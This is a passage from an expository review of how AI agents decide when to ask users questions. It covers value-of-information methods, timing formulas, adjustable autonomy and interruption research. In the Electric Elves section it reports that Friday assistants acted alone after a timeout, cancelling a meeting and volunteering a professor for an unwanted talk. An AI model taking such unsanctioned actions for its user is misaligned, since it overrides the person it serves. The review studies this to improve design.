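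The utilities in the table above fit this account. At p = 0.4, the best the system can do without asking is 0.62. If it knew whether the user wanted it to act, it would act or do nothing accordingly, for an expected utility of 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.94, so the value of the information is 0.32. Asking in effect subtracts 0.2 from this utility, whatever the answer, and so scores 0.74. Asking is worthwhile if and only if the value of information is more than 0.2, which means p is between 0.25 and about 0.78. The value peaks at p ≈ 0.53, where acting and doing nothing have about the same expected utility.

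An agent with several open choices also has to compare questions about different decisions. *On the Value of Information Across Decision Problems* distinguishes two measures of the value of information that analysts use when attitudes to risk matter: the expected increase in utility and the highest price one should pay for it. It advises against using the increase in utility for such comparisons.

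The guarantee that information never has negative value depends on the agent knowing how far to trust an answer. That is a reasonable assumption when the owner says she sells in euros. But if she says "store credit" just to get through a list of questions, and the agent treats this as a considered decision, it may do worse than if it had never asked. The agent could avoid this by giving less weight to hasty answers, but it would first have to recognise them.

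### Value of information in AI agents

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, applied Howard's idea to agents based on language models. Their agent starts with a list of things the user might want and assigns each a probability. It also has a small set of yes-or-no or multiple-choice questions it could ask. For each question, the language model predicts how likely each reply is and re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received that reply. The agent then calculates the question's value of information and subtracts a fixed cost c for the user's effort. If any question has a positive net value, the agent asks the best one and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts, and the conversation ends.

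Dong and colleagues tested the method on Twenty Questions games, flight recommendations and online shopping, using two 2025 models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. In the games, the agent had to identify an animal from a list of 100 for a reward of 1, or a patient's illness from a list of 15 for a reward of 10. In the flight task, the agent saw five of a user's past choices and picked one of three new flights. For the shopping task, the researchers removed details such as size or colour from complete requests. They compared the method with never asking, asking a fixed number of questions, prompting the model to ask when it needed to, and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold.

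Two games show how the stakes affected the number of questions. In the first, with a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent using the value of information correctly guessed "alpaca" after eight questions, with only 55 per cent confidence. An agent that waited for 90 per cent confidence reached the same answer after seventeen. In the medical game, the confidence-based agent stopped after nine questions and wrongly diagnosed irritable bowel syndrome. The agent using the value of information asked thirteen and correctly diagnosed constipation.

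In the flight task, GPT-4.1 asked about 1.5 questions on average with this method and earned the same reward as when it always asked four. In the shopping task, the method had little or no advantage. With a penalty of 0.05 per question, the agent scored 0.52 using the method, slightly below the 0.54 it scored without asking anything.

The researchers also varied the cost of a question in the two guessing games, using Gemini. They tried nine settings for the alternative methods and compared the best result with that of their own method.

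| Cost per question | Value-of-information agent | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

The method did well when the cost of asking was low, and it didn't have to be tuned to each cost as the alternatives did. The last row is more worrying, because there the method did worse than never asking. An agent that asks only when a question is worth more than it costs shouldn't do worse on average, so this result suggests that the method overestimated what it would learn. Dong and colleagues also found that the models' probabilities were less accurate for illnesses than for animals.

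Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, allow for the possibility that the user corrects the agent after it acts. Their system, REVOIR, compares two values:

V(act) = expected reward of acting now + expected reward of acting again after a correction − cost of the correction

V(ask) = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question and answer.

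If corrections take little effort, an agent can get nearly as much information by acting as by asking. One test used 2,000 ambiguous questions and a simulated user. In one version, the agent's answer ended the conversation; in the other, the user could correct it. Allowing corrections lowered the total number of questions and corrections under REVOIR but raised it under every other method tested with the same small model.

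REVOIR also did better than systems that ask questions simply to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, those systems were about as accurate when the answer ended the conversation, but they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions, so some of the information they gathered evidently didn't change the answer.

In a second test, agents planned household tasks such as making breakfast for simulated users with hidden preferences, for example for non-dairy milk. REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences, compared with 44 per cent for a model trained to ask good questions, and it asked roughly a fifth as many questions. REVOIR had to ask all its questions before it committed to a plan, while the other agents could ask along the way. The result shows that well-chosen early questions can beat poorly chosen ones spread over the task, but not that asking early is better, because the systems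 also chose their questions differently.

In all of these tests, the answers already exist but haven't been stated, so waiting could not have improved the replies. The methods also offer little guidance on asking questions in the middle of a task. Dong and colleagues' agent stops asking once it acts, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues say that REVOIR isn't yet designed to mix questions freely with the steps of a task in progress.

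### Comparing an early question with a later one

A simple formula can illustrate how the same reasoning extends to timing. The formula and its numbers are invented for this purpose and don't come from any experiment. Take one choice that the agent foresees at the start, and suppose it can either ask upfront or ask when it reaches the choice. The expected costs are

asking upfront: c₀ + r · e · R

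asking when reached: r · (c₁ + d · W).

Here c₀ is the cost to the owner of answering the question as part of an initial list, whether or not the choice arises. The choice arises with probability r. If it does, her early answer proves wrong with probability e, and the agent then has to do rework with cost R. Answering a later question has a higher cost, c₁, because the question interrupts her. There is also a chance d that waiting wastes work worth W, for instance because the agent has built something that conflicts with her answer.

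Let c₀ be 1 minute, c₁ 5 minutes, R and W 20 minutes each, and d 0.1. If r = 0.3 and e = 0.2, the expected time is 1 + 0.3 × 0.2 × 20 = 2.2 minutes for asking upfront and 0.3 × (5 + 0.1 × 20) = 2.1 minutes for asking when the assistant reaches the choice. Changing the probabilities gives the following results.

| Chance the choice arises (r) | Chance an early answer is wrong (e) | Asking upfront | Asking when reached |
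|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 2.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 4.6 | 6.3 |
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 10.0 | 6.3 |

If the choice has a 30 per cent chance of arising, the two policies are almost equally good. If it is nearly certain to arise, asking upfront is clearly better because it spares the owner a probable interruption later. But if half of all early answers prove wrong, the rework makes asking upfront the worse policy.

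Asking upfront is cheaper when

r · (c₁ + d · W − e · R) > c₀.

With e = 0.2, this means r has to be above one third. If e is 0.35 or more, the expected rework is at least as large as the cost of a later question, so asking when the choice is reached has the lower expected cost, however likely the choice is to arise.

The distinction between unstated answers and undecided choices mainly affects e. The currency is certain to matter, and the owner already knows it, so r is 1 and e is close to 0. Asking upfront then takes 1 minute, against 7 for asking later. Her answer about refunds is much more likely to change, which favors asking later, but asking early can still be better. If changing the rule takes the agent two minutes instead of twenty, then even with e = 0.5 and r = 0.9, an early question takes only 1.9 minutes on average.

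The agent can also choose for itself and report the choice. Suppose the owner needs m minutes to read the report, there is a chance g that she rejects the choice, and reversing it takes K minutes. The expected time is then r · (m + g · K). With r = 0.9, m = 0.5, g = 0.3 and K = 10, this comes to 3.15 minutes, less than either way of asking in the table. If she notices only after customers have bought under the wrong terms, and fixing the problem takes an hour, the expected time rises to nearly 17 minutes.

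The formula leaves out a loss that may matter more than the rework. Bratman's account of stable intentions suggests that the owner may never reopen a premature choice of store credit. If she doesn't, the agent has no rework to do, and the formula counts her early answer as a success even though she and her customers have to live with a worse policy. One could add a term for this loss, but an agent that only counts corrections wouldn't detect it.

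### Numbers that are hard to obtain

An agent could estimate r from records of similar jobs, and a coding agent can often tell how much work a change would take. The chance that an early answer proves wrong is harder to estimate, because doing so requires comparing people's early answers with the answers they would have given later.

Language models aren't a dependable source for the probabilities either. In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) checked how well four models' stated confidence matched their success on tasks of up to 50 steps. The stated confidence didn't consistently do better than a simple baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole runs also hid some overconfidence that appeared only late in a run. Overconfidence is a particular problem for asking when reached, because an overconfident agent will carry on when it should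 stop and ask.

How disruptive a question is changes from minute to minute. Horvitz, Apacible and Subramani found that two office workers stayed in a busy state for an average of 21 and 202 seconds before a better moment to interrupt them came, so a short delay might make a question much less disruptive. But the owner may take far longer than that to answer, especially if she has questions from several agents waiting. The losses from waiting also depend on what the question is about. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) measured the effect of answers given at different points in a run and found that information about the goal was useful only in the first tenth, while information about inputs helped until about halfway.

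Even with good estimates, someone has to decide how to weigh the costs against each other. The formula adds the owner's minutes to the agent's as if they were worth the same, but she may not mind if the agent spends twenty minutes redoing a page overnight. She may also care more about being fair to a customer with a cracked bowl than about any number of minutes. LookOut's users could adjust the utilities, and an agent could let the owner do the same, for example by telling it to ask about anything involving money.

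She might want to decide the refund terms herself even if the agent would nearly always choose as she would, because she is the one who has to answer to her customers. This is close to Shneiderman's concern about responsibility. Decision theory can account for this preference by assigning extra utility to outcomes in which she made the decision, but it can't determine how much extra, and we can't infer the amount from how often the agent has guessed correctly.

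## Models of waiting for a reply when one person serves several agents

Horvitz's thresholds for acting and asking are based on a fixed utility for asking a question, however long the reply takes. That suited LookOut, whose user was already looking at the message. But the pottery seller may be at her kiln for two hours, and she may have other agents waiting for her, such as one writing product descriptions and one comparing couriers. Until she replies, an agent can stay idle, work on something else, look for the answer itself, or stop waiting and make the choice.

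*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) found that more than 10 per cent of Codex users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that interactive agents at the company worked six hours for every hour worked by an employee in August 2026, and describes human attention as the bottleneck. *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that 80 per cent of delays in Claude sessions come from agents waiting for human input.

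### Asking, buying time and deciding alone

Research on adjustable autonomy studies systems that vary how much they decide for themselves. In *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World*, Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe (2002) describe an early example, the Electric Elves, which served their research group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software assistant called Friday that could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user as a speaker.

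The first version of Friday learned what to do and when to ask from its user's past choices. After asking, it waited indefinitely, while colleagues sat in a meeting room not knowing whether the user was coming. The developers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday decided alone. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting when the five minutes ran out. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he was unwilling to give. A third postponed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. An agent also cancelled a meeting with the division director, but that was because it had generalised badly from a few examples.

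Scerri and colleagues concluded that Friday needed to plan a whole sequence of moves before it asked. They write H(5)A for "ask the human, wait up to five minutes, then let the agent decide". Another move, D, gives the user more time to reply but has a drawback. For example, the agent might postpone the meeting once, by fifteen minutes. In the sequence HDHA, the agent asks, uses D to gain time, gives the user another chance to reply, and then decides itself.

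The value of a sequence depends on how good each party's decision would be, how soon the user is likely to reply, and how much the delay costs everyone else. For "ask, then decide alone at time T", the expected utility is

EU(HA) = ∫₀ᵀ f(t) · [Q_H(t) − W(t)] dt + P(no reply by T) · [Q_A(T) − W(T)],

where f(t) is the probability density of a reply at time t, Q_H and Q_A are the expected quality of the human's and the agent's decisions, and W(t) is the cost of having waited until t.

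For a small meeting with the user in the office, the researchers estimated a value of 14.8 for deciding alone at once, 41.9 for asking and then deciding alone, and −277 for asking and waiting indefinitely. For a large meeting at which an absent user was only a passive participant, asking first was worth no more than deciding alone, and arranging for more time made things worse.

An agent should stop waiting and decide for itself when the expected harm from waiting longer exceeds how much better the user's decision would be than its own. If each extra minute does no more harm than the last and a reply stays equally likely, an agent that was right to start waiting should keep waiting. This might be true of the shop's refund notice for most of the week. Once the potter's sister has a printer waiting for the text on Wednesday, the harm from delay rises sharply, and the agent would do better to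 ask the printer for another day or put in a provisional rule.

Higher stakes sometimes justify asking fewer questions. When Scerri and colleagues raised the penalty for keeping coworkers waiting, the agent Friday at first asked in more situations and then in fewer. Its own mistakes were tolerable when the penalty was low, but a slow reply would have done too much harm when the penalty was high.

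Ten people used the revised system heavily between June and December 2000. It monitored nearly 700 meetings, and for most users the assistants made at least half of the postponements without help. The assistants never repeated the first version's serious mistakes. However, nobody ran the two versions side by side, and the users also changed their behavior. Some came to meetings a minute or two early in case their assistant decided they were late. Users could also forbid particular actions, such as moving a meeting to lunchtime, or require Friday to ask in certain situations.

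### A question that stays pending

Friday dealt with one decision at a time and had nothing else to do while it waited. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models agents that have other work and share one person. In its running example, a purchasing manager has an agent for each purchase. The manager hasn't told an agent the longest acceptable delivery time, which may appear in old orders.

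The model divides time into periods. In each period, an agent can search the records once, do one unit of independent work (work that doesn't need the missing answer), or wait. It can also submit a question, which stays pending while the agent continues. The human is available in each period with probability a and then answers at most one question. If the agent finds the answer first, it withdraws the question. A task is complete when the agent has the answer and has finished the independent work. A central controller makes every agent's choices.

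There are four costs:

- w for each period in which a task is unfinished
- c for each search
- κ for each question submitted, because the notification interrupts the human
- η for each answer, because it takes the human's time.

An agent that withdraws its question in time avoids η but has already incurred κ. The controller's objective is to minimise the expected total over all tasks.

Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if it is there. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

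q(k) = pα(1 − α)ᵏ / (1 − p + p(1 − α)ᵏ).

The numerator is the probability that the answer is there, the first k searches all miss it and the next one finds it. The denominator is the probability that the first k searches fail, either because the answer isn't there or because they missed it. With p = 0.6 and α = 0.5, the first search succeeds with probability 0.30. After one failure, the next search succeeds with probability 0.15/0.70, or about 0.21, and after two, 0.075/0.55, or about 0.14. The probability falls because each failure makes it more likely that the answer isn't there.

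Consider a single agent that has finished its independent work. Its best policy has two thresholds, both of them numbers of failed searches. The first determines when it should ask. The second determines when it should stop searching while its question is pending and the human is away. At that stage, another search is worthwhile only if

q(k) · (η + w/a) > c,

since a success saves the human an answer and saves the task an average wait of 1/a periods. Let w and η be 1, a be 0.5 and c be 0.1. A success then saves 3, so the agent should keep searching while q(k) is above about 0.033, which means until it has failed five times.

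The threshold for asking also depends on κ. With the same numbers, the agent should ask at once if κ is 1.5 or less, after one failure if it is 3, and after six if it is 60. So an agent whose questions are very disruptive should keep searching past the point where it would have stopped if it had already asked. If notifications cause little disruption, the agent should ask first and search while it waits.

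### Asking early and continuing to work

The basic argument for an early, non-blocking question is that the wait can overlap with work the agent has to do anyway. Suppose only the owner can supply the answer, and the agent has b periods of independent work. If it works first and then asks, it finishes after b + 1/a periods on average. If it asks first and works while it waits, the average is

b + (1 − a)ᵇ / a,

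because it stands idle only if no reply has come by the time the work runs out. With four periods of work and an owner who is available in one period out of four, asking first brings the average down from 8 periods to about 5.3.

When the agent could also look for the answer, one might expect an agent with plenty to do to be in less of a hurry to ask. Wang and colleagues prove that the opposite can hold. In their example, a single search settles whether the records contain the answer, with p = 0.5. The other costs are 1, a search costs 0.1, and the human is available half the time. The expected total costs are:

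| Independent work left | Search first | Ask first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One unit | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search, because it would otherwise be idle for the period. An agent with a unit of work left would have to search instead of doing that work, but it can keep working while it waits for a human to answer. If it asks and the human is away, it uses the period to search. This policy is more efficient, but it raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50 to 75 per cent.

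That last step requires that the agent can search after asking and withdraw its question. If the interface doesn't allow this, asking first has a cost of 4.00, and the agent with work left should search first. Allowing withdrawal therefore lowers the total cost here but makes more work for the human. When Wang and colleagues allowed repeated searches, an extra unit of independent work raised the expected number of human answers in at least 88 per cent of the settings they examined. Judging agents by how seldom they ask would therefore penalise some of the better ones.

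Software for running agents can already let an agent work while it waits for a reply. *Nexus* (2026) describes a framework in which an agent can retrieve past records while a request for confirmation is open, but has to wait for the person's consent before taking any action that needs it.

### Competition for one person's attention

Every answer the owner gives one agent makes the others wait. The simplest way to handle this is to give each question a score based on its own task, such as its urgency, and answer the highest first. Wang and colleagues show that no such score is always optimal, using three tasks with no independent work and a human who is always available:

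- Task A costs 4 for each period of delay, and a search finds its answer with probability 0.75.
- Task B costs 1 for each period, and a search succeeds with probability 0.10.
- Task C costs 0.5 for each period, and no search can succeed.

With only A and B waiting, the expected cost is 6.100 if the human answers A first and 6.135 if the human answers B first. When C is also waiting, the expected cost is 7.650 with A first and 7.360 with B first. A will probably find its own answer while the human deals with B, which leaves the human free for C. If A goes first, B almost certainly still needs the human afterwards, and C has to wait behind it. A score based on each task alone would rank A and B the same way in both cases, so it can't give the better order in both.

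This seldom matters in practice when there are only a few tasks. The researchers compared 3,942 random sets of three tasks. Adding the third task reversed the order of the other two in 2.0 per cent of the sets and changed which question the human should answer first in 0.8 per cent.

The method they propose, the Pairwise Coordination Policy, allows for such effects without solving the whole problem, which grows exponentially with the number of tasks. It first calculates the cost of each task as if it had a human to itself. Then it solves each pair of tasks exactly with one shared human, and treats the extra cost as the price of sharing:

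price(i, j) = V(i and j together) − V(i alone) − V(j alone).

Suppose two tasks each need only an answer from the same human, who is available half the time, and their delay penalties are 4 and 1 per period. The task with the lower penalty should go second. It then waits two more periods on average, which adds a penalty of 2. To estimate the future penalty in any situation, the policy adds up the penalties for each task alone and the extra penalties for each pair of tasks. In each period, it picks the plan with the lowest total of immediate and estimated future penalties.

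The policy is optimal when at most two answers are missing. It is within a factor of two of optimal when only the human can supply the missing answers. It has no general guarantee while searches might still succeed.

On 864 synthetic sets of three or four tasks, its cost was on average 0.07 per cent above the optimum, and at most 1.87 per cent above it. Its cost was 18 per cent lower than that of always asking about the most urgent task, 31 per cent lower than that of asking in random order, and 29 per cent lower than that of having each agent finish its work, search once and then ask.

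Most of that gain doesn't come from accounting for shared attention. A simpler policy that treated each agent as if it had its own human was on average only 1.24 per cent above the optimum, although its worst case was 21 per cent above. The pairwise policy's advantage over this simpler one grew from 2.3 per cent with four tasks to 12.1 per cent with 48. So a person with three or four agents would benefit mainly from each agent weighing search, work and questions sensibly, while central coordination becomes worthwhile for someone with dozens.

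Wang and colleagues also had language models carry out the purchasing tasks. Each agent had to choose the cheapest of four suppliers that met an unstated delivery limit. Its two units of independent work were picking out the current quotes and calculating total costs. A search returned six documents, most or all of them decoys such as drafts and superseded requirements. A script played the manager. The table gives the average cost over ten sets of four tasks in each setting.

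| Manager available | Cost of a search | Pairwise policy | Each agent treated separately | Always ask | Search once, then ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.1 | 12.6 | 12.9 | 13.4 | 20.1 |
| Always | 1.5 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 13.4 | 25.3 |
| A quarter of the time | 0.1 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 42.1 | 44.5 |
| A quarter of the time | 1.5 | 40.3 | 46.6 | 46.6 | 45.4 |

Coordination made a clear difference only when the manager was scarce and searching carried a high penalty. No single agent gained enough from a search there to justify it, but a successful search freed the manager for the other agents. Coordinating the agents saved an average of 11.2 per cent compared with treating them separately. The saving varied widely between sets, with a standard deviation of 27.2 percentage points, though simulation of the same setting gave a similar average of 9.4 per cent.

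The agents chose the right supplier all 640 times and never mistook a decoy for the real requirement. However, the policy set when they searched and when they asked, so the study doesn't show whether a language model would time its own questions well.

### Wrong answers, hidden dependencies and undecided choices

The model assumes that every answer from the human or the records is correct and that an agent never acts on a guess, so it leaves out rework and the option of choosing and reporting the choice. Wrong answers could cancel the benefit of asking early. In the example with four periods of work, asking first saved about 2.7 periods. If half of all early answers were wrong, later answers were reliable, and each correction took more than about five and a half periods, the agent would do better to wait. Wang and colleagues suggest adding guesses and rework to the model.

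The agent also has to know from the start that something is missing and how much of its work can go ahead without it. The pottery seller's agent might assume the email receipt doesn't depend on the refund question, then discover that the receipt has to state the terms for returns. Part of the work it did while waiting would then have rested on a guess. It can't ask early about the last blue bowl, because it doesn't know at the start that the question will come up.

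The third assumption is that the requirement already exists. In one of the paper's examples, a coding agent asks whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount, which many shop owners will never have considered. For a choice like that, p is zero and so is q(k) for every k, so the agent shouldn't search. Under the model, it should then ask early whenever the wait might last longer than the work, because a later answer is never a better one. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* makes the same assumption, since its simulated user replies with the exact text that the experimenters removed from the task.

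The older model's formula for H(5)A lets the quality of the human's decision, Q_H(t), change with time, so a later answer can be better. Scerri and colleagues note that Friday sometimes did well to wait, because people can better predict whether they will be punctual as a meeting approaches. But they held Q_H(t) constant when they compared sequences, so their results don't show how much there is to gain from a later answer.

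Users took about five minutes on average to reply to a dialog box at their workstation, and about an hour to reply on a handheld device. Deciding whether to give a research talk took about two days. The talks were further off than most meetings, which may partly explain the longer delay, but one would also expect people to take longer when they had to make up their minds.

If undecided choices take days to settle, the agent has reason to mention them early without demanding an early answer. It could tell the owner on Monday that the page will need a refund rule by Friday, show her a draft on Wednesday and keep working in the meantime. She would have time to think and a draft to look at, though none of these models can represent the difference between a considered reply and a hasty one.

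Their treatment of the human's availability is also simple. In the newer model, the owner is equally likely to be free in every period and answers one question at a time. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that people often answer several questions in one sitting, which would ease the competition between agents and make it more important to have the questions ready when she sits down. The cost of a notification, κ, is also the same whatever she is doing when it arrives.

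## Experiments and workplace studies on the cost of interrupting people

A question from an agent probably disturbs the owner more while she is glazing a bowl than while waiting for the kettle to boil. Psychologists and interface researchers have measured how much the timing of an interruption matters, mostly by interrupting people at a computer and recording their speed, their mistakes and how they felt. Most of this research is older than AI agents, and its results need some care when applied to questions about work a person has handed over.

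### Interruptions at breakpoints and in mid-step

In *If Not Now, When?* (2004), Adamczyk and Bailey tested whether people mind an interruption less when it comes at a breakpoint, where one step of a task ends and the next begins. To find the breakpoints, they showed 25 people videos of computer tasks and asked them to mark where each step ended. They predicted that the best moments to interrupt would be between steps that most viewers had identified, and the worst would be in the middle of small steps on which viewers disagreed.

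Sixteen students then corrected documents, summarised short news clips and searched professors' web pages for a publication. A researcher followed each student's screen from another computer and, at the chosen moment, sent a full-screen window with the first paragraph of a news story. The student had to pick a headline for the story before going on. In the document task, the good moment came just after a correction and the bad one while the student was typing or selecting text. For comparison, the students also did some tasks with an interruption at a random moment and some with no interruption.

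On scales from 0 to 5, the students rated their annoyance 56 per cent higher when interrupted at bad moments than at good ones, their frustration 49 per cent higher and their time pressure 55 per cent higher. The paper's introduction describes the difference in annoyance as a 56 per cent reduction, but a 56 per cent rise corresponds to a 36 per cent reduction. The students also thought the program showed more respect for their work when it waited for a good moment. Between good and random moments, only time pressure differed significantly, so most of the benefit may come from avoiding the worst moments.

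Timing had no significant effect on how long the tasks took or on the resumption lag. The software logged events only to the nearest second, so it could have missed small differences. In the news task, interruptions at the bad moment also hid the clip while it was playing, which a message on the potter's phone wouldn't do.

Bailey and Konstan (2006) interrupted people either during tasks such as adding, counting and reading, or between tasks. People took 3 to 27 per cent longer to finish a task, made twice as many errors and reported 31 to 106 per cent more annoyance when the interruption came during the task rather than between tasks.

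In the 2004 experiment, a person watching the screen chose when to interrupt. Adamczyk, Iqbal and Bailey (2005), in *A Method, System, and Tools for Intelligent Interruption Management*, worked on software that could automatically defer interruptions to better moments. Iqbal and Bailey later built a system that used statistical models to recognise breakpoints from what people did on screen. In tests published in 2008, the system found breakpoints reasonably well but struggled to tell large ones from small ones. People reacted faster and felt less frustrated when it held notifications until a breakpoint than when it delivered them immediately. A coding agent could use the same approach while its user is typing, but it gets no such signals when the user is away from the computer, such as when loading a kiln.

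### Why it takes effort to return to a task

Erik Altmann and Gregory Trafton's memory-for-goals theory, published in 2002, explains the resumption lag by treating a suspended goal as a fading memory. At any moment a person acts on the goal with the highest activation, which the theory approximates as

m = ln(n / √T),

where n is the number of times she has called the goal to mind and T is the time since she formed it. Suppose the potter has thought of her next glazing step ten times in 100 seconds, so that its activation is ln(10/10) = 0. If she then spends five minutes on an agent's question without thinking about the glaze, T rises to 400 and the activation falls to ln(10/20), or about −0.69. She would have to call the step to mind ten more times to restore it, ignoring the time that takes.

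Her surroundings usually help, because in the theory a cue that she associates with the goal, such as the half-glazed bowl in front of her, also raises the goal's activation. A few seconds' warning helps too, because she can note what she was about to do. Long interruptions should be worse than short ones, but even a very short one has some effect. Medical Xpress' *Now where was I again?* (2009) describes work by Helen Hodgetts and Dylan Jones at Cardiff University, who found that people took longer than normal over the next step of a simple computer task after a five-second interruption.

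People sometimes never return to an interrupted task. McFarlane's *Comparison of Four Primary Methods for Coordinating the Interruption of People* (2002) recounts how an airline crew in Detroit broke off their preflight checklist to take new instructions from air traffic control. They never resumed the checklist, took off with the flaps in the wrong position and crashed.

A person in the middle of a step has intermediate information in mind, such as a running total. Borst, Taatgen and van Rijn (2015) call this the problem state, and their model assumes that people can hold only one at a time. If the interrupting task needs one too, the new problem state displaces the first, which the person must later retrieve or work out again. At a breakpoint, there is often nothing to displace. Their experiments supported the model, and Borst and colleagues recommend that software interrupt people when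 they have no problem state to lose, or preserve it for them.

If they are right, asking someone about a choice they haven't made should disrupt them more than asking for an answer they have but haven't stated, even if the agent's message is one line long in both cases. The potter can say "euros" while weighing out glaze without losing count of the grams. To settle the refund rule, she has to compare what each option would cost her and imagine a few awkward customers, and by then she has probably lost count.

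### Faster work under more stress

Interruptions don't always slow people down. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work*, Mark, Gudith and Klocke (2008) asked 48 people, most of them German university students, to play a human resources manager answering a backlog of emails in three sets of twelve. During two of the sets, a "supervisor" interrupted about every two minutes with questions by telephone or instant message. The questions in one set were about human resources, such as how many employees were in that day, while those in the other were about unrelated matters, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 people.

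| Average | No interruptions | Questions on the same topic | Questions on other topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes spent on the emails | 22.8 | 20.3 | 20.6 |
| Words per email | 31.5 | 29.2 | 30.2 |
| Errors | 1.94 | 1.93 | 1.84 |
| Stress (1–20) | 6.9 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| Frustration (1–20) | 4.7 | 6.6 | 6.5 |
| Effort (1–20) | 9.5 | 11.0 | 11.5 |

The participants finished the emails about 10 per cent faster with interruptions than without, and made no more errors. They wrote slightly less, and reported more stress, frustration and effort after only about 20 minutes of interrupted work. Mark and her coauthors suggest that people sped up because they expected to lose time.

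The times in the table exclude the minutes participants spent on the supervisor's questions, so the result doesn't mean that they finished the whole session sooner. They also knew that another question would soon follow, so they had more reason to hurry than the potter would if her agent asked her only one question in an afternoon.

Marsh (2010), in *Single And Multiple Interruptions Increase Task Performance Time*, found the opposite: interruptions made tasks take longer and had no effect on stress. Because these results conflict, a designer shouldn't count on people to make up the lost time or assume that a question will leave them stressed.

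### The figure of 23 minutes

Popular articles often claim that people need about 23 minutes to recover from an interruption. The number comes from observations of office workers in California. *The Nature of Managing Multiple Activities in the Workplace* (Gonzalez y Gonzalez, 2006), a doctoral dissertation supervised by Gloria Mark, reports an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds before people resumed interrupted work. *No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005) had already reported a slightly higher figure from an earlier stage of the same project, when it covered only one company.

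| | 2005 paper | 2006 dissertation |
|---|---|---|
| People observed | 24 | 36 |
| Interrupted work resumed the same day | 77.2% | 81.9% |
| Average time until resumed | 25 min 26 s | 23 min 15 s |
| Standard deviation | 54 min 48 s | 53 min 47 s |
| Other pieces of work in between | 2.26 | 1.92 |

Researchers followed each person for about three days and timed each activity to the second. They grouped phone calls, emails and documents into "working spheres", which are roughly projects, each with its own purpose, people and deadlines. They also timed how long people took to return to a sphere after breaking off work in it.

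That period includes the interruption itself and, on average, about two other pieces of work. It can also include lunch, because the researchers counted personal breaks as a kind of working sphere. In the dissertation, people had interrupted themselves in 42 per cent of the cases where they later resumed the work. The standard deviation is more than twice the average, so a few very long gaps probably raised the average well above the typical gap. But the average leaves out the roughly one-fifth of interrupted work that people didn't return to that day.

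None of this measures how long people took to concentrate again after returning to the work. In an interview with Gallup, Mark accurately described the result as the time until people resumed the work, and called it "not so long". Mark was more worried about the other tasks in between, which made it harder for people to find their place. *The Challenges of Multitasking*, a set of slides (Mark, 2008), presents the figure the same way.

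Press accounts were less consistent. A 2005 article quoted by Poynter (2005) said workers took 25 minutes to return to a task, which matches the earlier data. But UC Irvine's *Brain-Based Tips For Sharpening Your Focus*, a summary of a Forbes article, says people need over 23 minutes "to fully regain focus". The email experiment does not support this claim either. Its closest figure is 22.77 minutes, the average time people took to handle the emails when nobody interrupted them.

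The difference affects when an agent should ask. In the first example of the earlier cost formula, a later question took 5 minutes of the owner's time. Asking when the agent reached the choice averaged 2.1 minutes, about the same as the 2.2 minutes for asking upfront. If a designer uses 23 minutes instead of 5, the average for asking when the agent reaches the choice rises to 7.5 minutes, and waiting until then looks like a serious mistake. But the owner may spend most of those 23 minutes on other useful work.

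Iqbal and Horvitz (2007) got somewhat closer to measuring recovery by logging the computer use of 27 people for two weeks. After an alert led someone away from a task, the person spent about ten minutes on the detour and another ten to fifteen before returning to focused work on it. Here too, people were free to do other things before they went back. In *A Diary Study of Task Switching and Interruptions*, Czerwinski, Horvitz and Wilhite had information workers record their activities for a week, including how difficult it was to switch tasks. Unlike a log of windows, a diary can capture this difficulty, but it depends on people noticing and writing down each switch.

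In the California observations, people who sat beside their teammates worked for about 12 minutes at a stretch, compared with 10 for those who sat apart, even though a larger share of their work ended in an interruption (63 per cent compared with 49). Mark and colleagues think this is because neighbours could hear when someone was busy and waited for a phone call to end before speaking. An agent usually can't tell when someone is busy in this way.

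### McFarlane's four methods

When an agent can't tell whether its user is busy, it can announce that it needs attention and let her decide when to give it, if at all. McFarlane compared this approach, called negotiated interruption, with three others: immediate interruption, which requires a response at once; mediated interruption, in which another program picks the moment; and scheduled interruption, which comes at times fixed in advance.

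Thirty-six people played a video game in which they moved stretcher-bearers to catch diplomats jumping from an embassy. Each diplomat had to bounce three times to reach safety, and 59 jumped in each round of four and a half minutes. During the round, 80 small puzzles also appeared, each asking the player to match a shape by form or colour. A puzzle covered the game while it was on screen, but the diplomats kept jumping.

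| Method | In the experiment | A question from an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate | The puzzle covered the game as soon as it arose | A window that has to be answered before anything else |
| Negotiated | The screen flashed and the player chose when to switch | A quiet notice that the owner opens when she likes |
| Mediated | Software held puzzles back while many diplomats were in the air | Software holds the question until it detects a breakpoint |
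| Scheduled | Waiting puzzles appeared every 25 seconds | A group of questions at a planned checkpoint |

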